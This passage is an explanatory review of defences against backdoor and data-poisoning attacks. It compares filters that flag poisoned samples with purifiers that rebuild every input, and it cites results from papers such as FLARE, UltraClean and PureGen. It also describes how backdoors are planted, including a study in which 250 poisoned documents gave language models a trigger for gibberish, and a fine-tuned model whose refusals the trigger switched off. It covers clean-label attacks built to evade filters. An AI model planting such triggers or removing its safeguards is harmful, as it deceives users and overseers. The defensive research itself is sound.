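# Backdoor defences that transform every input instead of flagging the poisoned ones

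## Backdoors and the two ways to treat an input that may be poisoned

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a pattern or a phrase. The model works as its owner expects on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Defences that work on the data rather than the model fall into two kinds. A filtering defence looks for poisoned samples and removes them. A transforming defence alters every sample to try to destroy any trigger, without identifying which ones are poisoned.

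### How an attacker plants a backdoor

In the best-known image example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a detector that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of each sign, and changed the label of the altered stop signs to "speed limit". After training on the poisoned data, the detector could recognise the signs but had also learned to associate the yellow square with a speed limit.

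The resulting detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On clean images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. A careful buyer might notice that drop, but it looks more like mediocre training than sabotage. The backdoor was easier to see inside the network, at least for someone who already had the trigger, because some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the image.

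Language models can carry backdoors too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to make models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) drawn at random from the vocabulary. The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, according to Anthropic's account of the study.

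The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

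The team chose gibberish, a mild harm, because they could measure it in a model that had only been pretrained. Anthropic cautions that nobody yet knows whether so few documents would be enough for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a more harmful backdoor by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the data.

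### Two threat models

Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add a certain number of documents to the training data, whereas Gu and colleagues assume one who does the training. A user sends the design of a network to an outside trainer and accepts the finished weights if their accuracy on a private test set reaches some threshold. The trainer may poison the data, change the learning settings or write the weights by hand.

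Most work on defences adopts one of two threat models, or sets of assumptions about what each side controls. In the supplied-data setting, the attacker contributes some of the training data and the defender trains the model, so the defender can act before any backdoor exists. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can poison the dataset freely but cannot touch the training process, which the defender fully controls.

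In the supplied-model setting, the attacker delivers a finished model and the defender controls only the inputs. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who has no access to the model's parameters or training data and doesn't know which images carry a trigger. This defender can't remove the backdoor from the weights and can only try to keep the trigger from reaching the model. Partial retraining may not help much. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored detector for American signs on Swedish ones, and the new detector scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the old trigger.

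Success at cleaning training data is weak evidence of success at cleaning inputs to a trained model, and vice versa. A defender who cleans training data has to remove enough of the trigger that a new model can't learn it, while one who cleans inputs has to remove enough that it can't activate a backdoor the model has already learned, possibly from many strong examples. The attacker could also have trained the model to respond to damaged triggers.

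### Poisoned samples with correct labels

A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has altered to implant a backdoor or another unwanted behaviour. Many papers, including *SemPurify*, also use "poisoned" for an input that carries the trigger when the model is in use. The altered stop signs were flawed as poisoned samples because anyone who looked at them would see that the labels were wrong.

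Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that mislabelling can expose poisoned images. They hid 100 mislabelled poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. They then trained a simple classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to rank the training set by how badly each image fitted its label. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned.

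An attacker can avoid this with a clean-label attack, in which the altered samples keep their correct labels and so look ordinary to a reviewer. The simplest version adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, but it hardly works. Turner and colleagues found that, even at a poisoning rate of 25%, it succeeded more than half the time for only one class. If a model can recognise a bird from its feathers and beak, it is unlikely to learn to rely on a pattern in the corner. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger, either by blending them slightly towards another class with a generative model or by adding a small perturbation computed to mislead a classifier. A person still sees a bird, but the model can now learn the trigger more easily than the bird's features.

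*Checkerboard* (2026) describes the same competition between the trigger and the genuine features of the target class. Many effective clean-label attacks overcome it with resource-intensive optimisation. *Checkerboard* instead proposes a trigger computed from a formula that does not depend on the training data, which would let attackers with fewer resources carry out such attacks.

Some clean-label poisons need no trigger. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests its defence against two of them, Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope. These attacks change training images slightly, typically by no more than 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, so that the trained model misclassifies a few particular images that the attacker never alters. They are not backdoors in the sense used above, but they appear in the same result tables as backdoors, and a good score against them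 does not show that a defence removes triggers.

### Two measures

Two numbers describe how well an attack or a defence has worked. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a test input with true label $y$, and $A$ the function by which the attacker adds the trigger. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y]$$

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's chosen output:

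$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(A(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}]$$

The condition after the bar excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues include it, but the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula without it. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10% on the survey's formula, because it classifies the target-class images correctly. A defence that brings the rate down to 10% may therefore have removed the backdoor completely or left a tenth of the attacks working, depending on the formula used.

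Clean accuracy and attack success rate have to be defined differently for text. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They measured clean accuracy as the share of outputs that stayed in English when the trigger was absent, and attack success rate as the share that switched to German when it was present.

A defence can lower the attack success rate without making the model's answers correct. If it blurs a stop sign until the model can only guess, most guesses may miss the attacker's target, and the rate falls. Yu and colleagues therefore require the model to classify a cleaned input correctly, which is stricter than requiring only that it avoid the attacker's label.

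### Filters and transformations as functions

A filter computes some score of suspicion $s(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\theta$. It returns either the sample, unchanged, or a rejection, written here as $\bot$:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } s(x) \le \theta \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A transformation returns only an altered sample $T(x)$ for every input $x$, with no verdict on whether $x$ is poisoned. For images, Bhat and colleagues write theirs as a function from $\mathbb{R}^D$ to $\mathbb{R}^D$, which takes a list of $D$ pixel values and returns another list of the same length. Their function also involves chance, so the same image can come out slightly different each time.

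When the defender applies it to inputs at use, a transformation succeeds if the model classifies both kinds of input correctly:

$$f(T(x)) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(T(A(x))) = y$$

The same $T$ has to meet both conditions, because the defender does not know whether the input is $x$ or $A(x)$. Leaving every input unchanged satisfies the left-hand condition as well as the model can, and replacing every image with a grey square destroys every trigger. The difficulty is meeting both conditions at once, whereas the difficulty for a filter is telling clean inputs from poisoned ones.

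A filter removes samples from the training data, while a transformation keeps them all, with their original labels. If a transformation wipes the yellow square off a stop sign labelled "speed limit", the model still trains on a mislabelled image, but that image no longer links the square to the label. *DATAELIXIR*, by Zhou, Lv and colleagues, also assigns new labels. To do so, it first sorts the samples into benign, poisoned and suspicious ones, which makes it a hybrid of filter and transformation.

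Each kind of defence can work on training data or on inputs at inference time. FLARE, a filter by Hou and colleagues, gathers unusually high or low activations from all of a network's hidden layers, uses them to split the training set into two clusters, and discards the more tightly packed one. TeCo, which Abbasi and colleagues include in their survey, filters inputs at inference time. It corrupts an input in controlled ways and checks whether the model's predictions stay consistent.

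| Applied to | Filter: returns $x$ or a rejection | Transformation: returns $T(x)$ for every $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | FLARE, by Hou and colleagues: discards a cluster of suspicious samples | PureGen, by Bhat and colleagues: rebuilds the images with a generative model |
| Inputs at use | TeCo, in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues: checks predictions under corruption | SemPurify, by Yu and colleagues: blurs each image and restores it |

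Only a defender who trains the model can use the options in the upper row. Those in the lower row are available in both settings, provided that the defence does not need access to the model's internals.

The word "purification" has more than one meaning in this literature. Hou and colleagues use it for removing samples, which is filtering. In the narrower sense, a purifier is a transforming defence that uses a generative model to rebuild the input, aiming to keep its content and remove the trigger. Simple blurring transforms the input without a generative model, so it is not a purifier in this sense.

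A third approach repairs the model's weights, for instance by pruning neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, instead of filtering or transforming the data. It has a separate literature.

### How a generative model can rebuild an input

Many purifiers use an autoencoder or a diffusion model. An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder that turns an image into a compact code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training pushes the rebuilt image towards the original, so the code comes to hold what ordinary images have in common and has little room for a rare detail such as a trigger. A diffusion model has a forward process that adds a little random noise to an image at each step, $x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise and $\beta_t$ sets the amount. After many steps, only noise remains. The reverse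 process is a neural network trained on many images to remove the noise one step at a time.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) shows how tightly an autoencoder can compress an image. Its encoder reduces an image of 32 by 32 pixels to a grid of 8 by 8 positions, each holding one of 512 entries from a learned list. The grid takes 576 bits, compared with 24,576 for the original image. The decoder has to supply the rest from what it learned in training.

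A diffusion model creates a new picture by starting from pure noise. A purifier instead starts from the suspect image, runs the forward process only until the noise hides the trigger but not the main shapes, and then runs the reverse process. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used this procedure against small perturbations that fool a model at use, which need no backdoor. Zhou and colleagues explain why it should also work on triggers: the network restores what it has learned from benign images, which doesn't include the trigger. Too little noise leaves the trigger in place, while too much makes the network replace the image's content with plausible detail of its own. Bhat and colleagues used 75 steps for one of their main scenarios, compared with 1,000 in a standard diffusion model.

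## What is lost and gained when nothing is flagged

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of 50,000 training images, and the defender has a filter that flags 95% of poisoned images (its detection rate) and 5% of clean ones (its false positive rate). The filter removes 475 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones. The defender keeps 47,050 images, 25 of them still poisoned, and has a set of 2,950 suspects, of which only about 16% are poisoned.

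A transforming defence alters all 50,000 images and returns them without flagging any. The defender loses no images, but the new model has to learn from slightly degraded copies of 49,500 clean ones. Experiments can test whether this reduces accuracy more than discarding some images would, and Bhat and colleagues have run purifiers and a filter called EPIC against the same attacks. The defender also doesn't find out whether anyone attacked, or whether the transformation removed the triggers.

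The figure of 16% is so low because poisoned images are rare. If a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, and the filter has detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $\varphi$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\varphi}$$

In the example, 1% of the data is poisoned ($\pi = 0.01$). Hou and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both poison 10% in their main tests, and at that rate about 68% of the items the same filter flags would be poisoned. Flags therefore look more trustworthy in these tests than they would against a small attack.

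### What a flag is worth, and what it costs

When images are flagged, a person can inspect them, and the defender can drop a supplier if many of the suspects come from it. Hou and colleagues list tracing poisoned samples to their origins as one aim of cleaning a dataset. If the defender only transforms the inputs, the same attacker can keep contributing data unnoticed. Flagging inputs to a working model may also help to catch someone in the act of using a backdoor, as Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*.

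Flagged samples can also help repair a model that has already learned the backdoor, but a defence that only transforms inputs doesn't identify any. Hou and colleagues first train the model away from the attacker's labels on the flagged samples, then train it on the remaining data to restore its ordinary performance. In tests against 15 attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this left the attack success rate below 7% in every case.

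However, the filter in the example would be a poor way to tell whether a dataset has been poisoned. It would flag 2,500 images in a dataset with no poisoned images, compared with 2,950 in the poisoned one. An error of one percentage point in the defender's estimate of the false positive rate could account for that difference. Human review would help, but reviewers would have to check about six flagged images for every poisoned one, and they might well mistake the clean-label poisoned images for ordinary ones.

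Flagging also has drawbacks. A filter on training data discards good images, and one on a working model turns away honest users, one in twenty of them at the rate in the example. An attacker whose input is refused also learns that this version of the trigger failed and can try another. Transforming every input has only a limited advantage here, because an attacker who can see the model's answer also learns whether the trigger worked.

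Filtering can strengthen an attack. In *UltraClean*, Zhao and Lao (2023) tested an older filter, Spectral Signatures, on three versions of the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues. In one version, the filter removed 52% of the poisoned images, but the attack success rate of the retrained model rose from 83% to 98%. Zhao and Lao suggest that the filter removed so many clean images that the poisoned ones made up a larger share of what was left.

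### The errors that a defender can measure

A defender who has some images known to be clean can measure a filter's false positive rate by counting how many of them it flags. For a transformation, the defender can compare the model's accuracy on clean images with and without it. Neither test shows how many poisoned samples the filter misses or how much of a trigger the transformation leaves behind, because measuring either requires samples with the attacker's trigger. Defenders can test with triggers they make themselves, but the results may not hold for the attacker's.

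Do, Harikumar and colleagues show the size of this blind spot in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, where they test a filter called STRIP. STRIP blends an input with 100 random clean images and checks whether the model's predictions stay unusually certain, as they would if a strong trigger kept forcing the same answer. They set its threshold so that it would flag 10% of clean images. STRIP then missed almost no triggered inputs from two attacks on CIFAR-10, but it missed more than 90% from two attacks whose triggers vary from image to image. A defender with only clean images would have seen STRIP flag 10% of them in either case.

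### Why leftovers matter in absolute numbers

Whether a 95% detection rate is enough depends on how many poisoned samples remain and how many an attack needs. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number needed hardly grew with the size of the language model or its training data, and 250 poisoned documents were always enough.

A filter that catches 95% of poisoned documents leaves an attacker who plants 250 with about a dozen, well below the 100 that failed in those experiments. An attacker who plants 5,000 is left with 250, and those 5,000 would still make up only about 0.003% of the largest model's training tokens. The same arithmetic applies to a transformation that leaves the trigger intact in one document out of twenty. This assumes that the surviving documents are as potent as the rest, which may not be true.

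With images, the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor to work varies a great deal from one attack to another. Zhao and Lao used their own filter on a CIFAR-10 training set with 2,000 clean-label poisoned images. When it had caught 94.65% of them, 107 remained, and the attack still worked 53% of the time. The rate fell to 1.6% only when they removed more of the dataset, leaving 52 poisoned images. Another attack placed 400 poisoned images, none with a visible trigger, among more than a million from the ImageNet collection. The filter left 171 of them, and the attack success rate fell from 48% to 9%. The detection rate is therefore not enough to determine whether the 25 images left over in the example are harmless.

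The share of images that are poisoned can matter as well as their number. In the Spectral Signatures result, the attack grew stronger as the number of poisoned images fell by half, which is hard to explain by number alone.

### FLARE, a filter that uses every layer

Many filters rely on the assumption that a model learns a trigger more easily than it learns the genuine features of a class. Hou and colleagues show that this fails for two kinds of attack. An all-to-all attack gives each poisoned image the label of the next class, so the model still has to recognise the object before it can give the wrong answer. An untargeted attack gives poisoned images random labels. Hou and colleagues tested five older filters against such attacks on CIFAR-10, and none caught more than 35% of the poisoned images in any test.

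Their own filter, FLARE, first trains a model on the suspect data. Each layer of the model turns an image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where a pattern occurs. FLARE puts the maps on a common scale and takes the most unusual value from each. It combines the values from all the layers into a long description of the image, compresses that description, and then groups the images by how densely they lie together.

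Poisoned images share a trigger, so they should stay in one group even as the required density rises. Hou and colleagues measure this as stability, $\kappa = \lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}$, where a group forms at density $\lambda_{\text{start}}$ and breaks up at $\lambda_{\text{end}}$. Clean images tend to split by class, especially in deeper layers. FLARE therefore drops the last layers one at a time until the clean images stay together, then divides the dataset in two and flags the more stable group.

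On CIFAR-10, FLARE caught at least 95.76% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks and 80.52% in the other, an untargeted attack that slightly warps the image. It never flagged more than 0.27% of the clean images. Models trained on the remaining images responded to the triggers about as often as a model that had never seen poisoned data. In two untargeted attacks, they still responded more than half the time, because the triggers are strong enough to confuse a model without a backdoor.

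FLARE would also be much better than the filter in the example at showing whether a dataset is poisoned. It always picks out one group of images, even in clean data, but in clean CIFAR-10 that group held only 0.01% of the images, or about five. In Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with more classes, it held 2.89%, so a small attack there would be harder to notice.

These results depend on a threshold for how firmly the clean images must hold together. Hou and colleagues found little change between 0.01 and 0.03, but at 0.04 FLARE discarded 34% of the clean images in a test with a clean-label attack. A defender would at least notice a loss that large. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 2%, twice the rate in the example.

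### Attacks that hide the difference

Spectral Signatures and several related filters look for poisoned samples in a model's latent space, the internal features from which it computes its answer. They assume latent separability, meaning that the poisoned and clean images labelled with the target class form separate clusters. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed this separation for many known attacks and then designed attacks that avoid it.

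The features of poisoned and clean images may form separate clusters because the trigger produces an overwhelming signal, or because the model learns the trigger as a shortcut unconnected with its main task. Some attacks remove both causes by adding the trigger to some images and leaving their labels correct. A model that relied only on the trigger would misclassify these images, so it has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture, and the features of poisoned and clean images become more alike.

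The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, Qi and colleagues put faint or partial triggers in the training data and use the full trigger only against the finished model, where it is strong enough to activate the backdoor. Different images get different parts of the trigger, which makes them less likely to form a compact cluster. The attacker needs to control only a small part of the training data. Qi and colleagues report that the attacks kept a high success rate, barely reduced accuracy on clean images and got past existing filters of this kind.

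Hou and colleagues tested FLARE on one of these attacks. It caught 92.10% of the poisoned images and flagged 1.05% of the clean ones, which they take as a sign of robustness. This is a good result for a filter, but in a 50,000-image dataset with 10% of the images poisoned, it leaves almost 400 poisoned images. The attack also predates FLARE, and Qi and colleagues aimed it at filters that mainly use the last hidden layer. An attacker who knew about FLARE would try to hide the difference between poisoned and clean images in all the layers.

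A defence that transforms every input doesn't need to distinguish poisoned inputs from clean ones, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding the difference between them in the model's features. Whether the defence works depends only on whether the trigger survives the transformation.

### Whether to detect before acting

Writing about model repair, Li and colleagues argue that a defender should try to remove a backdoor only after detecting one. Most repair methods change a model's parameters using a small set of clean images, which can damage its accuracy. If the defender repairs every model, the clean ones may lose accuracy for no benefit, and the computation spent on them is wasted.

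When Do and colleagues applied two input purifiers of their own to a CIFAR-10 classifier with no backdoor, its accuracy fell by 4.67 points with one and 7.81 with the other. An organisation that runs a purifier permanently accepts this kind of loss even if nobody ever attacks.

A defender who waits for a detector does nothing if the detector misses the backdoor. Li and colleagues rely on detectors that reconstruct the trigger, the best known of which is Neural Cleanse. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images from other classes to it, and it reports a backdoor if one class needs a much smaller change than the rest. In tests by Do and colleagues, Neural Cleanse failed completely against all-to-all attacks, in which no single class stands out. One of their purifiers reduced the success rate of such attacks to between 0.3% and 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and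 a set of traffic signs, but a defender who waited for Neural Cleanse to report a backdoor would never have used it.

### Transforming a sample in order to judge it

Some defences combine the two approaches. They transform a sample and flag it if the model's answer changes. The idea has a theoretical basis, since a transformation that is sound in a certain formal sense provably yields a detector.

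The two purifiers by Do and colleagues are Variational Input Filtering (VIF) and Adversarial Input Filtering (AIF). Despite their names, both rebuild images instead of rejecting them. VIF is an autoencoder $T$ that learns from clean labelled images to minimise

$$-\log p_f(y \mid T(x)) + \lambda_1 \lVert T(x) - x \rVert + \lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term penalises rebuilt images that the classifier $f$ gets wrong, and the second penalises those that look different from the original. The last term limits how much information about the image the code $z$ can carry, by keeping the distribution of codes $q$ close to a fixed distribution $p$. If $\lambda_2$ is too small, the trigger survives, and if it is too large, the rebuilt image loses so much of the picture that accuracy falls. AIF adds a second network that generates triggers to fool the classifier,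 and the purifier learns to undo them.

Do and colleagues then add a comparison, which they call Filtering-then-Contrasting:

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } f(T(x)) = f(x) \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system returns the answer for the unaltered input when the two answers agree and refuses otherwise, so the purifier causes refusals instead of wrong answers. On the CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor, the comparison rejected 8.63% of clean images with AIF and 12.30% with VIF. Both figures are higher than the accuracy lost when the purifiers are used alone, because the answer can also change on an image that the classifier had already got wrong. Do and colleagues say that false positives affect only throughput and not accuracy. That may be fair for sorting photographs, but not for driving, where a car needs an answer for each road sign it has to read.

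With AIF, the comparison missed between 0.89% and 5.93% of triggered images across five attacks on CIFAR-10. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits on which the classifier was only about 79% accurate, it missed between 7.71% and 18.65%. A miss usually means the trigger survived the purifier and produced the attacker's answer both times. The comparison therefore stops few attacks that the purifier alone would let through. It flags triggered inputs and keeps the original answer for clean ones, but it gives up the corrected answers for triggered inputs. With AIF alone, accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images was only 6 to 12 points below the classifier's usual accuracy on clean images.

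UltraClean, by Zhao and Lao, makes a similar comparison on training data. They train a model on the suspect images and make two smoothed copies of each image, one by averaging similar regions and one by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. If $v$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the class probabilities that the model gives for the original and the two copies, the score is

$$s = \lVert v - v_1 \rVert_1 + \lVert v - v_2 \rVert_1$$

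Smoothing an image should change the model's answer more when the answer depends on a trigger. UltraClean scores each image by the size of this change and removes a fixed share of the images, starting with the highest scores. Zhao and Lao then train a new model on the rest. With 30% of the images removed, UltraClean caught an average of 97.78% of the poisoned images across four attacks that give them wrong labels, and the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 3% or less.

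Zhao and Lao also trained models directly on the smoothed images without removing any. A BadNets-type attack still succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 100% without any defence. When they used the same smoothing only to choose which images to discard, the attack succeeded 0.83% of the time. The smoothing disturbed the trigger enough to change a trained model's predictions, but left enough of it for a new model to learn. Both smoothing methods are simple, so the result doesn't show that a purifier would fail in the same way. It does show that comparing a model's predictions before and after a transformation can help identify poisoned images even when training on the transformed images gives little protection.

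UltraClean's flags are less informative than FLARE's. It removes a chosen share of the images whether or not any are poisoned, so the removals don't indicate whether the dataset is poisoned. In the test with 2,000 clean-label poisoned images, only about 13% of the images it removed were poisoned. Removing 30% of the images from a clean dataset hardly affected accuracy, but in a test on traffic signs accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.5%.

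The traffic-sign test used an attack that lays a faint wave pattern over the whole image. UltraClean removed 30% of the data and caught 40% of the poisoned images, which is barely better than chance. But the attack success rate fell from 52% to 2%, so the poisoned images it removed may have mattered more than those it missed. When Zhao and Lao made the attack by Turner and colleagues subtler to evade UltraClean, it still succeeded between 22% and 48% of the time after cleaning.

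DataElixir, by Zhou and colleagues, uses a diffusion model for the comparison. It puts each training image through five rounds of noising and denoising and keeps the last ten pictures from each round. A model trained on the suspect data then classifies all 50. If the pictures keep the original label, the image counts as benign, and if they consistently get a different one, it counts as poisoned. If the second most common label appears at least five times, the image counts as suspicious.

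DataElixir transforms every image in order to judge it, then flags a class. Poisoned images come from many classes, so after cleaning, the images that carry the target label should scatter over many labels, whereas false alarms should be fewer and less varied. DataElixir looks for a label that stands out in this way. It replaces only the poisoned and suspicious images that carry that label, giving each a rebuilt picture and a new label, and returns every other image to the dataset unchanged.

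On CIFAR-10, the defence caught an average of 97.92% of the poisoned images and wrongly relabelled 1.27% of the clean ones, and the attack success rate fell to 1.51%. It can also signal that a dataset is poisoned. The score for how far a label stands out averaged 5.4 for the true target in poisoned data and never exceeded 1.7 in clean data, and the threshold was 2. Zhou and colleagues tested up to three target labels at once, but in an all-to-all attack every label is a target, so no label might stand out.

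The comparison also depends on the diffusion model not having learned the trigger. When Zhou and colleagues trained a diffusion model on data with a BadNets trigger and used it to clean data with the same trigger, DataElixir still relabelled 85% of the poisoned images, but more than 700 remained and the attack success rate was 99.76%. Against four other attacks, the same diffusion model worked about as well as one trained on clean data.

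## Rewriting training images before the model learns from them

DataElixir, by Zhou and colleagues, rewrites images mainly to identify the poisoned ones. With PureGen and PureVQ-GAN, the defender rebuilds every training image without checking which are poisoned, then trains a classifier on the results as usual.

### PureGen: moving an image towards more natural ones

Bhat and colleagues built PureGen in two versions. The first uses an energy-based model, a neural network $G_\theta$ that gives each image a single number, its energy. The energy determines how probable the image is:

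$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, e^{-G_\theta(x)}\, q(x)$$

Here $q$ is a simple reference distribution and $Z(\theta)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the network to lower the energy of real photographs and raise the energy of images the model generates, so natural-looking pictures end up with low energy. Bhat and colleagues found that poisoned images have much higher energy than clean ones, even when a person can't see the difference.

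To purify an image, the defender starts from it and repeats a small step known as a Langevin update:

$$x_{\tau+\Delta\tau} = x_\tau - \Delta\tau\,\nabla_{x_\tau} G_\theta(x_\tau) + \sqrt{2\Delta\tau}\,\varepsilon_\tau$$

The middle term shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the energy, and the last term adds fresh random noise $\varepsilon_\tau$. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting image, so the trigger is gone, but so is the original horse or truck. A short run keeps the kind of object the same, so a horse is still a horse, though it looks slightly different. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, 2020) had already used this balance to clean inputs to a trained classifier. Bhat and colleagues applied it to training data, using 150 steps for a classifier trained from scratch.

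The second version of PureGen uses a diffusion model. Bhat and colleagues trained it on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise steps, so that it specialises in repairing lightly damaged pictures. It can't produce a realistic picture from pure noise, but it seems to purify slightly better than a model trained on all 1,000 steps. In one test, the attack success rate was 7.14% with the 250-step model and 9.12% with the standard one, although the results varied between classes by more than that difference.

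To choose the number of steps, Bhat and colleagues added a known perturbation $\delta$ to clean images $x$, purified the result, and checked whether the output was closer to $x + \delta$ or to $x$. It became closer to $x$ after about 150 Langevin steps or 75 diffusion steps. A defender facing an unknown attack can't repeat this check, because it requires both the clean and the poisoned version of an image.

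The energy-based version stays closer to the original image, while the diffusion version removes larger perturbations but loses more detail. The diffusion version is also slower, taking 4,181 seconds to purify CIFAR-10 compared with 923 for the energy-based version. Training one classifier on the same hardware took 3,690 seconds. The defender only has to purify each dataset once, however many classifiers are then trained on it.

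### PureVQ-GAN: rebuilding an image from a fixed list of parts

Branch and colleagues replaced the repeated steps with a single pass through an autoencoder, which they report is more than 50 times faster. For each position of the 8 by 8 grid, the encoder produces a vector $z_e(x)$ of 256 numbers. The purifier then replaces it with the nearest of the 512 learned entries, which together form the codebook:

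$$e_q = \arg\min_{e_k \in \{e_1,\dots,e_{512}\}} \lVert z_e(x) - e_k \rVert_2$$

The decoder rebuilds the image $\hat{x}$ from the chosen entries. A perturbation too small to change which entry is nearest at any position has no effect on the output. Branch and colleagues argue that an attacker can't control the choice of entries precisely enough to get a trigger through, but they don't prove it.

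Three losses train the purifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}} = \beta\,\lVert z_e - \text{sg}[e_q] \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \text{sg}[z_e] - e_q \rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D_{\text{adv}}(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D_{\text{adv}}(\hat{x}))]$$

The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ penalises differences between the rebuilt image and the original. The codebook loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}}$ moves the encoder's vectors and the codebook entries closer together. The symbol sg marks a quantity treated as a constant during training, so each term adjusts either the encoder's vectors or the codebook entries, and $\beta = 0.25$ gives the encoder's term less weight. In the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$, $D_{\text{adv}}$ is a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell training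 images from rebuilt ones. The discriminator is trained to maximise this loss, while the autoencoder is trained to minimise the sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$.

Branch and colleagues also trained a version without the discriminator. It still protected the classifier well, but the rebuilt images were blurry and accuracy fell. Shrinking the codebook to 64 entries also left the protection intact but removed some detail from the images. The codebook therefore seems to provide most of the protection against these attacks, while the discriminator and the larger codebook preserve image quality.

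### What clean data a defender needs

A purifier has to learn what ordinary images look like. Bhat and colleagues trained PureGen on photographs from outside the dataset they wanted to clean. For CIFAR-10 they used 70,000 ImageNet pictures, but the training images needn't closely resemble the dataset being cleaned. A diffusion model trained on pictures of food gave almost the same protection, with clean accuracy of 88.35% instead of 90.99%. A ready-made model for drawing anime characters, downloaded from Hugging Face, did about as well as their own, though they warn that nobody knows how secure the training data of such a model was.

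*ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defends against poisons that lower a model's overall accuracy instead of planting a backdoor. The attacker perturbs every training image, so the defender has no clean majority to learn from. According to Wang and colleagues, one earlier purifier needed the entire clean training set and another needed a fifth of it. ECLIPSE needs a set of clean images of the same kind that is less than 5% of the size of the training set. It copies these images many times and trains a diffusion model from scratch on the enlarged set. Exact copies worked better than cropping, rotating or mixing the images, possibly because the diffusion model learns a different kind of picture from altered images.

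ECLIPSE then adds noise to each suspect image and removes that noise. Wang and colleagues prove that added noise never increases the difference between the distributions of poisoned and clean images, but they don't prove how quickly it shrinks. In their tests, noise masked fine-grained perturbations faster than broad, smooth ones. Enough noise to mask the smooth ones would have ruined the images, so ECLIPSE uses a moderate amount. It then turns some images grey at random and adds a little more noise to mask the remaining perturbations.

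Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, ask for a small reference set that is mostly, but not entirely, clean. The defender can produce it in-house or let a detector select it from the suspect data, in which case Mendata is partly a filter. A ready-made network $f$ turns each image into a list of features. Mendata looks for a small change $\delta_i$ to each remaining image $x_i$ that makes the features of those images, taken together, resemble those of the reference images $r_j$. It measures the remaining difference by the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other:

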